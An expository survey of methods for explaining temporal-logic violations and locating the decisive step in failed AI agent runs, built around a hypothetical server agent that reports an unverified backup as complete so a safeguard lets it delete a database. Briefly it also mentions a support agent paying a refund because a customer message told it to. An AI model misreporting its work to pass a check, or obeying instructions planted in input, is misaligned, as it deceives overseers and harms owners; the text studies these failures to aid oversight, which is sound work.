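The server agent's counterexample has eight states, from the initial state s₀ to s₇, the state after step 7. The property G(delete → verified) requires *delete* to be false or *verified* to be true in every state. The nine bottom values are *verified* in all eight states, where it is false, and *delete* in s₇, where it is true. Flipping either variable in s₇ removes the violation. Flipping *verified* in an earlier state makes no difference, because the agent deletes nothing there. So in a model with fifty variables, only two of the counterexample's 400 values get a red dot, *delete*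 and *verified* in s₇.

Contingencies matter when several requirements fail together. Suppose the owner also requires a person's approval, so the property becomes G(delete → (verified ∧ approved)), where ∧ means "and", and the agent has neither. Flipping *verified* alone doesn't remove the violation, because the approval is still missing. But if *approved* is flipped first, *verified* becomes critical, and vice versa. All three variables therefore get a dot in s₇, so the overseer can see both missing requirements. Beer and colleagues point out that a minimal unsatisfiable core, the kind of explanation behind lifting, would not show both. One such core could contain only the deletion and the missing approval, omitting the failed check.

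The dots do not show which changes must be made together, so an overseer might conclude that obtaining approval would be enough. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) avoids this by computing two kinds of sets. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of values that guarantees the violation, whatever the other values are. A minimal intervention is a minimal set of values that can be changed to remove the violation. In this example, the sufficient reasons are {*delete*, *verified*} and {*delete*, *approved*}, and the minimal interventions are {*delete*} and {*verified*, *approved*}. The overseer learns that the agent must either not delete or obtain both the check and the approval.

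Sufficient reasons and minimal interventions determine each other, since every sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one value with every minimal intervention. Fionda and colleagues prove that, for traces of fixed length, their minimal interventions are the same as the causes defined by Meng and Alrajeh (2025), who extended Beer and colleagues' approach from single values to sets.

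Red dots have two other limits. They mark the causes of only the first violation, so if the agent then deleted a second unchecked database, that deletion would have no dots. Beer and colleagues say that a small change to the algorithm would cover later violations. The dots also may not narrow the search when the violation is that something never happened. If the property were F verified, which requires only that some check eventually pass, every state would have a dot, because a pass in any state would satisfy the property.

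### Finding the dots quickly

Computing the causes exactly may require trying many contingencies. For each of the server agent's nine bottom values, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of the other bottom values to flip, and each additional bottom value doubles that number. Beer and colleagues show that the exact computation is NP-complete. RuleBase PE uses a faster approximation because engineers wait at the screen for the dots.

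The approximation first rewrites the property so that "not" appears only directly in front of variables. G(delete → verified) becomes G(¬delete ∨ verified), or "in every state, either no deletion or a passed check". It then works through the formula and the trace with these rules:

- For a variable, or a variable with "not", mark its value in the current state if that part of the formula is false there.
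- For "A and B", combine the marks from A and B.
- For "A or B", combine the marks if both parts are false, and otherwise mark nothing.
- For "in every state, A", use the marks from A if A is false in the current state, and otherwise move to the next state.

The other time operators have similar rules. From s₀ to s₆, "no deletion" is true, so the algorithm marks nothing and moves on. In s₇, both parts are false, so it marks *delete* and *verified*.

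The algorithm marks every true cause, but it may also mark other values. Beer and colleagues give the example a U (b U c), where "p U q" means that p must hold until q does, and q must eventually hold. On a trace where a is true in the first state and everything else is false, the algorithm also marks b in the first state. Making b true there could help only if b U c could still hold from the second state on, but then a in the first state would already be enough, so b never makes a difference.

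On three formulas based on real hardware specifications, the algorithm found exactly the true causes. In theory, its running time grows linearly with the length of the formula and of the trace. It took under two seconds for a simple rule on traces of up to 5,000 clock cycles, but 70 seconds for a rule with several time operators on 1,000 cycles. Beer and colleagues say the dots substantially speed up understanding, but they base this on experience and user feedback and report no measurements.

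### Changing the steps instead of the values

The two dots show the overseer which rule the agent broke and when. They don't mark the status file because the property doesn't refer to it. To find out how the run reached the violation, one can intervene on the steps and let the server respond. The table shows the results for the original run, without the nightly script.

| Change to the run | What follows | Violation? |
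|---|---|---|
| Leave out step 1, 2 or 4 | Nothing relevant changes | yes |
| Leave out step 3 | The check finds no copy, but the agent still writes "backup complete" | yes |
| Leave out step 5 | The copy stays unchecked | yes |
| Let the check in step 5 pass | *verified* becomes true | no |
| Leave out step 6 | The safeguard blocks the deletion | no |
| Leave out step 7 | The old database stays | no |

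Steps 5, 6 and 7 are therefore all causes, whereas ddmin kept only 6 and 7 because it can change a step only by removing it. Removal is the natural alternative for steps 6 and 7. But step 5, the check, can also return a different result, and the violation depended on which result it returned.

Removing any single step from a 1-minimal run prevents the violation, so every step passes a but-for test within that shortened run. The same step may not pass the test in the original run, which is why ddmin could misidentify the safe deletion of backup A as a cause.

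For an overseer, {5, 6, 7} is the better answer, because someone who sees the timed-out check will not send the plan back to have a check added. The list does not show which of the three steps to change, but the overseer can work that out. Nobody can guarantee that a check will never time out, and the agent has to delete the old database to free the disk space. So the step to change is step 6, which should write "backup complete" only if the check has passed.

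### Does it matter if the changed run is impossible?

The main objection to red dots is that a trace with a flipped value may not be a possible run of the system, and it seems odd to explain what happened by something that could not have happened. If *verified* is flipped only in s₇, the copy passes its check as the agent deletes the original, although no check is running. If *delete* is flipped, the agent completes step 7 with "backup complete" in the status file, but the database is not deleted. The model of the server agent allows neither of these runs.

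Beer and colleagues intend the dots for a narrower purpose, which is to show an engineer when the property failed and which of its conditions failed, before anyone looks for the fault in the design. That depends only on the property and the trace, so the tool doesn't analyse the system and can work with any model checker, and with simulations. The dots explain why the trace counts as a violation, whether or not the system could produce the altered trace. An overseer who takes them as an explanation of the agent's behaviour would misread them.

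Other researchers want causes that explain the system's behaviour. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) discusses a definition by Coenen and colleagues that looks for causes only among a system's inputs, which one can change freely because they do not depend on one another. In the server agent's model, the only input is the result of the check, so this approach would identify the timeout as the cause and never the agent's write to the status file. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024), which covers rules with time limits, instead builds an automaton that follows the recorded run except at the events under test.

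However, restricting the analysis to possible runs can exclude a run that reveals the flaw. The server agent's plan always writes "backup complete", so the analysis would exclude the run without step 6, which does reveal it. *Explaining hyperproperty violations*, which deals with properties that compare several runs, concludes that finding actual causes requires changing the system itself under a contingency. That seems right for an overseer, who wants to know how the plan should be different. The current plan need not be able to produce the changed run, but the rest of the system should respond to the change as it really would. The safeguard responds this way in the table of interventions, but when a tool flips one value in a trace, the rest of the trace stays the same.

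### Following causes through a diagram

*Oeritte* (Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues, 2021) is a tool for explaining property violations in industrial control systems, which engineers often draw as function block diagrams. Each block computes its outputs from its inputs, and lines carry values from one block to the next. Oeritte first finds the values that made the property false, then traces each one back through the diagram. Engineers can also ask for an explanation of any other value.

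Oeritte defines a cause of a target value as a minimal set of values from which the target follows, block by block, in the direction information flows. If an AND block has one true and one false input, the false input alone explains the false output, so the tool ignores the true one. If an OR block has two true inputs, each is enough to explain the true output, so the tool shows both. At a delay block, the tool traces the cause to the previous time step. Because Oeritte uses only the system's own rules and values from the counterexample, without flipping any, it never has to consider an impossible run.

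In a diagram of the server agent, the safeguard would be an AND block that allows the deletion if the agent requests it and the status file reads "backup complete". The tool would trace back from the red dot on *delete* to both inputs, and from the status file to step 6. The trail ends there because what the agent writes in step 6 does not depend on anything. A separate trail leads from the dot on *verified* back through the timeout in step 5. An overseer could see that the two trails never meet, although the check should determine what the agent writes.

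Ovsiannikova and colleagues applied Oeritte to a nuclear power plant's safety control system, whose blocks have exact definitions. The server agent's fixed plan could be drawn the same way. But if a language model chooses each step during the run, the most important block is the model, and no simple rule traces its output to particular inputs.

### Comparing the failure with correct runs

Debbi distinguishes methods that analyse only the counterexample from those that compare it with successful runs. Comparison is an attractive alternative to red dots because it uses runs that the system, or at least its model, can produce. It also identifies places in the program instead of variables in the property.

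Ball, Naik and Rajamani (2003), in *From Symptom to Cause*, built such a method into SLAM, Microsoft's model checker for C programs. The method marks the transitions of a failing trace that occur in no correct trace. In their example, a program must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. The failing trace runs through lines 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the only correct trace runs through lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Only line 4, where the program should have released the lock, is unique to the failing trace.

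Ball and colleagues checked 30 Windows device drivers against two rules and obtained 15 failing traces. In 11 of them, their method marked the real cause, as they confirmed by hand. The marked parts were one to seven transitions long, in traces of 44 to 248 transitions, so an engineer had far less to read. The method found nothing in the other four. In one, the model was too coarse and included correct traces that the real program could not produce. In the other three, every part of the failing trace also appeared in some correct trace.

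One of those three examples is almost the same as the server agent's flaw. A program calls a function, ignores the result and sets its status to SUCCESS. When the function succeeds, the program calls it and sets the status with the same lines, and nothing goes wrong. The lines that the function executes when it fails also appear in a correct trace, in which the program uses the result. The server agent likewise carries out the same steps whether the check passes or times out, so comparing the steps would reveal no difference.

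Ball and colleagues note that comparing the values of variables as well would catch such cases, but this method marks everything from the cause to the end of the trace. For the server agent, it marks steps 5, 6 and 7, the same answer as the interventions. This match is partly luck, because if the agent compressed its logs between steps 5 and 6, the method would mark the compression too.

Groce compares the failure with the single most similar successful run. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an effect depends on a cause if the effect is also absent in the most similar possible worlds without the cause. Groce replaces possible worlds with runs of a program. Each assignment in the program gets its own variable, and the distance between runs a and b is the number of variables with different values:

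d(a, b) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(n), where Δ(i) is 0 if a and b agree on variable i, and 1 if they differ.

A solver then finds a successful run with the smallest distance from the counterexample, and the tool, called explain, shows the differences. A further step, Δ-slicing, removes differences that do not affect the property by letting some variables return to their values in the counterexample. This can create an impossible run, but the tool shows the user only the remaining differences between the two real runs.

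When several successful runs are equally close, the tool picks one arbitrarily. The lines it highlights also depend on which counterexample it is given. Groce's example is a short program that should find the smallest and largest of three numbers, but one line updates the largest where it should update the smallest. With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the closest successful run has 1 as its second input and skips the faulty line, so the tool highlights that line. For another counterexample in a nearly identical program, the closest successful run differs in its third input. Both runs execute the faulty line, and the tool highlights a correct line instead.

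*Understanding Counterexamples with explain*, by Groce, Kroening and Lerda, describes a larger test on faulty versions of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on commercial aircraft. One counterexample had 112 states and violated a rule of the form "if P, then not Q". The first explanation was useless because the closest successful run made P false, so the rule no longer applied. After the user told the tool to keep P true, the first line it highlighted contained the fault, a ">" that should have been "≥".

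Groce scored the explanations of five faulty versions by the share of the program that an ideal reader could skip. This reader starts at the marked lines, follows the program's dependencies outwards and recognises a faulty line on sight. The original counterexamples scored between 0.35 and 0.51. After slicing, the tool's first explanations scored 0.88 for one version and 0 for the other four, because slicing had removed the faulty line. After the user added assumptions, those four scored between 0.88 and 0.93. In one case, the user had to require that TCAS be switched on, because a run with the system off was closer to the counterexample than a useful run was. For an AI agent, the closest safe run might be one in which it does nothing.

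The method can be very accurate, but it needed added assumptions to guide it in four of the five cases. Groce says most of these assumptions follow from the form of the property, so a tool could add them automatically. Others require knowledge of the program, which an overseer may not have.

For the server agent, the closest successful run is the one where the check passes. It differs from the counterexample in the result of step 5 and in the value of *verified* from then on. The tool would therefore show the overseer the timeout but not the write to the status file, which is the same in both runs. As with TCAS, the overseer could add an assumption, here that the check times out. The solver would then find no successful run, and the overseer would learn that the plan has no safe way to handle a timeout.

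## Can the decisive step in an AI agent's run be found?

Changing the server agent's steps one at a time identified three actual causes of the early deletion: the timeout, the write to the status file and the deletion itself. Someone who wants to repair the agent also needs to know where it first went wrong. Researchers who study AI agents call this problem failure attribution, and they usually look for a single decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

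Suppose the server agent no longer follows a fixed plan but chooses each action after seeing the last result. After the timeout in step 5, it could run the check again or ask a person for help. Instead, in step 6, it reports a backup that it has not verified. If it had written "backup not verified", the safeguard would have blocked the deletion, so step 6 is decisive. Correcting step 7 would also have saved the database, but step 6 came first. Step 5 is not decisive because the agent was right to run the check and the timeout was not its mistake.

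This answer depends on a judgement about what counts as a mistake. The formal definition given by Wang and colleagues doesn't mention mistakes. It calls a step decisive if some replacement for it, with all earlier steps unchanged, leads to success. Read literally, this makes step 1 decisive, because the agent could have started by asking a person to supervise the whole job. The researchers avoid this by telling annotators to count a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction.

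### Reading the finished trace

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trace and ask it to name the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive step. The best method at the time found the marked step in 14.2% of cases.

The score is low partly because the most visible errors often come late. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked on the wrong thing at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It spent the later steps on failed attempts to recover. Those attempts can look worse than the click, so a model that scores each step separately tends to pick one of them as the decisive step.

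AgentRx, a system that Barke and colleagues built in 2026, gives the judging model more information. It generates constraints that the run should satisfy, checks the trace against them and logs the violations. The judging model then uses this log to choose the decisive step. For the server agent, one constraint might be that the status file may report a backup only after the check has passed. The log would then show violations at steps 6 and 7. If the system generated only the owner's rule about deletion, the log would show only the violation at step 7.

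*CatchBench* (2026) notes that AgentRx comes with 170 failed traces annotated by people. When Deng and colleagues ran AgentRx on Who&When with three 2026 models, it found the marked step in 36% to 40% of cases. The same models found the step in only 15% to 18% of cases when they simply read the whole trace.

TrajAudit, the tool by Wang and colleagues, is for coding agents, whose traces consist mostly of tool output. It works in three stages:

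1. A language model reads the failed test and its error message, and guesses which phase of the work went wrong.
2. The tool hides every output that contains neither a code change nor a warning word such as "exception" or "fail".
3. A second model call, the investigator, reads the shortened trace with the guess in mind and opens hidden outputs when it needs them.

Wang and colleagues tested TrajAudit on 102 failed coding runs with an average of 52 steps. It found the exact step in 52.0% of them, compared with 30.4% for the best alternative, and came within three steps in 65.7%. Removing either supporting stage lowered its accuracy, to 34.3% without the initial guess and to 38.2% without hiding outputs. Surprisingly, accuracy also fell slightly, to 49.0%, when the tool received a correct solution for comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solution made the tool focus on the code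 changes rather than on earlier planning mistakes.

Selective retrieval can miss important results. If "timeout" were missing from the list of warning words, the tool would hide the most important result in the server agent's trace, and the investigator might never open it.

DeFA, a system by Deng and colleagues, traces which earlier steps each step took information from, then flags suspicious steps and follows their effects through the run. In one example, an agent retrieved a ranking of films, a second agent missed one film when comparing it with another ranking, and the final answer was five shared films instead of six. DeFA identified the comparison as the decisive step because the retrieved ranking was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake. On Who&When, it found the marked step in 49% to 53% of cases.

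### Repeating one decision

Methods of the other kind change a step and run the agent again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that has the agent repeat one decision and measures how often the outcome changes. For the server agent, it would work as follows:

1. Record exactly what the agent had in front of it before each action: its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages.
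2. Define the bad outcome, here the deletion of a database whose backup has not passed a check.
3. Choose a step and keep all earlier steps as they were.
4. Have the same model choose that step again, then let it continue to the end. Do this many times.
5. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run, and compute a confidence interval for the difference.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other step.

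The table shows invented results for a test server on which the check always times out.

| Step chosen again | Unsafe deletions in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 3 | 38 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 39 |
| 7 | 100 |

Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 6, although listing the files has nothing to do with the deletion. This is because the agent also decides again at step 6 when the run is restarted from step 1, and it often makes a better decision. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the table this is step 6, the last point at which a new decision still saves the database.

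The rule is sensitive to small effects. If the agent backed out of the deletion in five of the 100 reruns from step 7, the confidence interval for step 7 would also exclude zero, and the tool would select that step instead. More seriously, the method cannot find a mistake that the agent always makes. If the agent wrote "backup complete" after every timeout, repeating step 6 would change nothing and no step would show an effect, though a developer would still want to know about step 6. Shah's tool can also force a different action, edit a tool's result or the message history, or switch to another model, and any of these might reveal such a mistake.

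Testing one step at a time also gives misleading results when a failure requires two mistakes together. Shah's example is an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the tool redraws it. Redrawing either step alone lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, although the probability can fall by at most 1.

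Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoid this double counting. Let v(S) be the probability of a bad outcome when the tool keeps the steps in S as recorded and draws the others again. Then v(∅) = 0.3² = 0.09, v({1}) = v({2}) = 0.3 and v({1, 2}) = 1. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in v when the tool adds that step to the kept set, taken over all orders in which it could add the steps. For each of the two steps, this gives:

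φ = ½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The two values add up to 0.91, which equals v({1, 2}) − v(∅). Shah's tool estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step a value of about zero. Each additional step doubles the number of possible sets, so the tool estimates the values from a random sample of orderings of the steps.

Shah validated the tool only on artificial models with known answers and demonstrated it with simulated tools. It does not cover real tools with side effects, so the server agent would again need a disposable server.

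### Correcting a suspected step

A tool can pick out a suspected faulty step, correct it and test whether the run then succeeds, without repeating every decision. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems in which one agent directs several others. It divides the log into separate attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model identifies a suspected faulty step and writes a revised instruction or plan. The system then restarts from that point with everything earlier unchanged.

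DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of web tasks, 28% on a set of general assistant tasks and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its guesses. The rest remained undecided, for example because an agent did not carry out the new instruction. Ma and colleagues also found that several different corrections could each repair the same run. A successful correction is therefore good evidence that the repair works, but not that the tool found the only fault.

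*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) tries up to three corrections for each step of a failed run. It counts a step as responsible if at least one correction leads to success, and keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. However, it executed the corrected runs only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed.

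Chance can make a useless correction look effective. If a restart without any correction would succeed 30% of the time, then at least one of three useless corrections, each tried once, would appear to work about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). To tell whether a correction helped, a tester should also restart the run from the same step without it and compare the success rates.

### What the benchmark scores measure

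A score on Who&When is reliable only if the marked steps are correct. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of its runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In some, the agents had tried several strategies and made a different mistake in each. In others, two agents shared the blame, or the marked step contained no clear error. GPT-5 agreed with the labels in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* likewise argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that benchmarks that accept only one answer understate how well language models do this task.

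*Who&When Pro*, which Liu and colleagues released in July 2026, creates failures in successful runs, which avoids the need to judge finished runs. The procedure replays a run exactly up to some step, causes an error there, and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the procedure keeps the result only if the outcome changes from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, with each run labelled with the step, the agent and the type of error.

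Current models do much better on these runs. Deng and colleagues tried the three models from their Who&When test on 300 of the text-based runs. The models named the exact step in 68% to 72% of cases just by reading the whole trace, and in 76% to 80% with DeFA. AgentRx no longer helped, as the models named the exact step in 64% to 69% of cases with it.

Unfortunately, some of the errors are easy to spot because of how they are inserted. The procedure adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, which makes the agent's reasoning at that step look different. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that examines each step's reasoning separately. It cannot compare a step with the rest of the run, so it could not detect, for example, that a reported backup had never passed its check. It still found the faulty step in 100% of runs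 from one agent system and 95% from another.

In the first of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stops right after the added error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels learned to rely on this pattern. They scored almost 100% on the original runs, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which were not trained on the labels, scored only 56% to 59% on the original runs. Adding the later reasoning lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by at most 9 points, so they were evidently not relying on the pattern.

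Which method scores better can depend on whether the errors are artificial or natural. On another benchmark that contains both, a word-counting classifier found 66% of the artificial errors and GPT-4.1 found 48%, but the classifier found 20% of the natural errors and GPT-4.1 found 55%. An overseer would face natural errors, so a high score on *Who&When Pro* is weak evidence that a tool would help them.

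### Measuring where the chances fell

If people and models disagree about the decisive step, one can try to measure it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart an agent many times from different points in a failed run. Let V(hₜ) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history after step t. The loss at step t is:

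Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

The losses over a failed run add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the decisive step. In the invented figures for the server agent, the chance of a safe run is about 0.6 before step 6 and zero after it, so step 6 is decisive by this measure too.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to 47 failed runs of a coding agent, with about 331 restarts per run. They also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to read each trace and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the measured decisive step. The real disagreement is smaller than this, because the measurement is imprecise and found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulated repetitions.

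Directly testing the steps that the models named is more informative. In 64 of 95 cases, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at the named step, although with as few as 16 restarts on each side of the step, the test could miss small losses. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator reported one in only 1 of the 10. However, the measured chance of success also did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps that the study tested.

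Wang and colleagues ran a different kind of test, which is why their results seem to contradict these. In 30 of their labelled runs, annotators corrected the marked step, and the restarted agent succeeded every time. They gave the agent a better step than it had produced, such as a correct diagnosis of the bug, whereas Shen and colleagues compared the agent's chances of success before and after the step it actually took. If an agent almost always misreads a certain kind of bug, its chances are poor before the misreading and no worse afterwards, but a correct reading could still let the run succeed.

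The correction test is more relevant to an overseer because it identifies something worth changing even if the agent makes the mistake every time. The measured losses are more useful for deciding when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting from scratch at the point indicated by their measurements would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the models identified would lower it slightly.

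The measurements also suggest that a run often has no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances declined gradually, and no step accounted for at least half of the total loss. Naming one step as decisive in such a run gives an overseer a false impression of precision.

### Is the restored run the same run?

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that labels based only on reading a trace have a more basic problem. A finished trace shows that an event came before a failure, but not whether the event caused it.

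Their own analysis of a collection of attacks on agents illustrates the difficulty. Among the attacks that succeeded, 84.9% had reached the agent through a response from a service, and the rest through local sources such as files or the agent's memory. That figure mostly reflects how the collection was built, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack through a service response. It is therefore weak evidence that agents trust service responses too much.

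Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want reruns to support any claim about why an agent failed. Under their proposal, a tester would restore a state from the middle of the run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue. The tester would also provide a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. They found no such certificate for the methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay, DoVer, CausalFlow and *Who&When Pro*.

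They showed why it matters with 24 states from a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. They saved each state, restored it five times, and continued each time with a fixed program of correct actions, without a language model. The snapshots were byte-identical, and the five restored runs always agreed with one another. But the restored runs differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate.

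The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls would fail. The original run had already used some of these numbers, but every restored run started again from the first. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the original run. Rebuilding a state by repeating the recorded actions from the start with the same random seed also worked.

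The same omission could mislead someone testing the server agent. Suppose a random number determines whether the check times out, and the tester restores the server to its state just before step 5, then slightly changes the agent's instructions. If the check now passes, the database is safe, and the tester may credit the new instructions when the check passed only because the random number was different.

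In the experiment, the final grade never changed, because the fixed program retried each failed call until it succeeded. A language model might instead give up or try something else, and nobody has measured how much this would affect results for real agents. The model also adds its own randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, none of four repetitions gave the same response, while all 34 did on a system they controlled.

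Exact replay may therefore be impossible with a hosted model. The tester can still restart the unchanged run many times and check that each outcome occurs about as often as in the original setting. Shen and colleagues did this for five runs, restarting them from the beginning, and found no significant difference. They also repeated the recorded commands of each run and compared every output and changed file with the record. This succeeded for 70 of 94 runs. They excluded the others, which had printed values that varied between executions. Such checks make the remaining results more trustworthy, but those results omit the runs that are hardest to replay.

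### When the task succeeds but the agent breaks a rule

The benchmarks above consist of runs in which an agent failed at its task. But the server agent freed the disk space it was supposed to free, and if the copy is intact, the owner may never notice a problem. A test of the final result would pass, so a tool that looks for the origin of a failed test would have no failure to trace.

Measuring the chance of task success could even be misleading. Step 6 got the deletion past the safeguard, which both raised the agent's chance of completing its task and caused the safety violation. A judging model that looks for steps that lower the chance of success would have little reason to choose step 6.

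A monitor for the safety property can replace the task's test, as it can when shortening unsafe runs. Shah's tool allows this because the user defines the bad outcome. In Shah's example, a support agent issues a refund because a customer's message contains an instruction to do so. The decisive step is the agent's decision to pay, one step before the payment.

But a monitor alone makes it too easy to "correct" a run. An agent that does nothing never deletes a database too early, so replacing any step before the deletion with "stop" counts as a success. A tester could also require the corrected run to free the disk space. But if the check never passes, no run can do that safely, and the best the agent can do is leave the disk full and ask for help. The tester has to decide in advance whether that counts as a success.

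Existing scores are also a poor measure of how well a method finds harmful actions, because many of the failures are of a different kind. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failed runs of customer service agents. Replay confirmed in only 66 of them that an action had put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and by convention the point where it did so, near the end, was labeled as the decisive step. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the paper's data, but it did little better than guessing on the 66 confirmed cases.

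A safety violation such as the early deletion resembles those 66 cases. Naagarajan and Streif label each case with the first action after which the correct actions can no longer reach the goal. If the server agent's goal is to keep the old database, this would be step 7, because someone could still correct the status file after step 6. An overseer watching the run needs to know about step 7, the last action they can stop, but they need to know about step 6 to prevent the same violation next time.

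## How can many possible failures be shown at once?

The methods so far explain one failing run at a time. But the server's owner may have requirements that no single run can show to be violated. For example, the agent must always keep some way of getting a verified backup, it may delete the old database too early in at most 5% of runs, and nothing it publishes may depend on confidential data. To show that one of these requirements fails, a tool has to present several runs or part of the model, condensed enough for a person to read.

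### When a possibility is lost

Linear temporal logic judges each run separately. Computation tree logic, or CTL, is a branching-time logic. It treats everything that could follow a state as a tree, and its formulas can refer to all paths through the tree (A) or to some path (E). The owner's first requirement becomes:

AG EF verified

AG means "in every state the agent can reach", and EF means "some path from here leads to a state where". So a passed check must still be possible, whatever has happened.

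The eight-step plan breaks this requirement when the check times out, because the plan never runs the check again. The evidence has to contain the five steps that lead to the timeout and show that no continuation from there includes a passed check. The plan has only one continuation, steps 6 to 8, but a log of those steps would look the same if the agent could have rerun the check and didn't.

*Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Busard and Pecheur, 2012) builds on the tree-like counterexamples of Clarke and colleagues, which combine paths and loops in a tree. One path shows how the main claim fails. If that claim contains other claims, side branches from the states along the path explain them. Busard and Pecheur also label each state with the parts of the property it satisfies, and each branch with the part it explains.

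In one example, Alice picks a number from 10 to 100 and Bob has to work out whether it is prime. He may ask only three times whether some number divides it. The property being checked is that Bob always finds out eventually. In the counterexample, the number is 19 and Bob learns that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. Nothing in that run looks wrong. At each state along the run, the tree adds one prime and one non-prime that fit the answers so far, which proves that Bob cannot tell whether the number is prime. After the last answer, the non-prime could be 49. The server agent is in Bob's position after a timeout, because an intact copy and a damaged one would look the same to it.

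Such trees grow quickly when claims are nested. Busard and Pecheur also model three cryptographers trying to find out whether one of them paid for dinner. One claim is that the second cryptographer will eventually know whether the first knows whether the second knows whether the first paid. Its counterexample has 75 nodes and 37 branches. In the worst case, a property with D nested path operators needs on the order of |S|^D nodes, where |S| is the number of states in the model. For 13 states and three operators, that is about 2,000 nodes. Busard and Pecheur's viewer lets people fold branches away, and the model checker can stop at a chosen depth.

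Their trees also don't explain claims about all paths. The tool only prints such a claim as a label, because an explanation might need the whole system. This is a serious gap for the server agent. Its tree would show the five-step path to the timeout, ending in a state labelled "on all paths from here, the check never passes". The overseer would have to accept that claim, the most important part of the evidence, without an explanation.

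*Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) fills this gap by distinguishing closed states from open ones. A state is closed if the evidence includes every transition that leaves it in the model. To show that some path exists, a tool can leave the states along it open, since other transitions make no difference. To show that no such path exists, the tool has to close the states it passes through. For the server agent, the evidence has five open states before the timeout and four closed ones from the timeout onwards, so the overseer can see that nothing is missing after the timeout. The evidence leaves out the four states that follow a passed check.

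The smallest evidence can omit whether an intermediate state satisfies one part of the formula. Rensink argues that this makes the evidence harder to understand, so Rensink's tool can restore those values, even though the evidence is then longer than necessary. The tool can also combine the evidence for all states into one diagram per temporal operator, which would mean two diagrams for the formula AG EF verified. Rensink did not test the diagrams on readers and accepts that they help only with small models.

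### When the limit is a probability

Suppose the server agent now has some freedom in what it does after the check, and the check can also report a mismatch between the copy and the original.

| Result of the check | Probability | Chance that the agent then deletes | Probability of an unsafe deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Timeout | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Mismatch | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

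The agent deletes the database unsafely with probability 0.09. Debbi describes a variant of CTL that replaces "all paths" or "some path" with a limit on the probability. In this logic, the owner's limit of 5% can be written as P≤0.05(F unsafe). A single unsafe run does not refute this property, because the property allows some unsafe runs. A counterexample is a set of unsafe paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.

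The timeout path alone is a counterexample to a limit of 0.05, but a counterexample to a limit of 0.085 needs both unsafe paths. There is no counterexample to a limit of 0.10 because the agent stays within it. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) calls a counterexample minimal if it has the fewest possible paths, and "most indicative" if it also has the highest total probability among the minimal ones.

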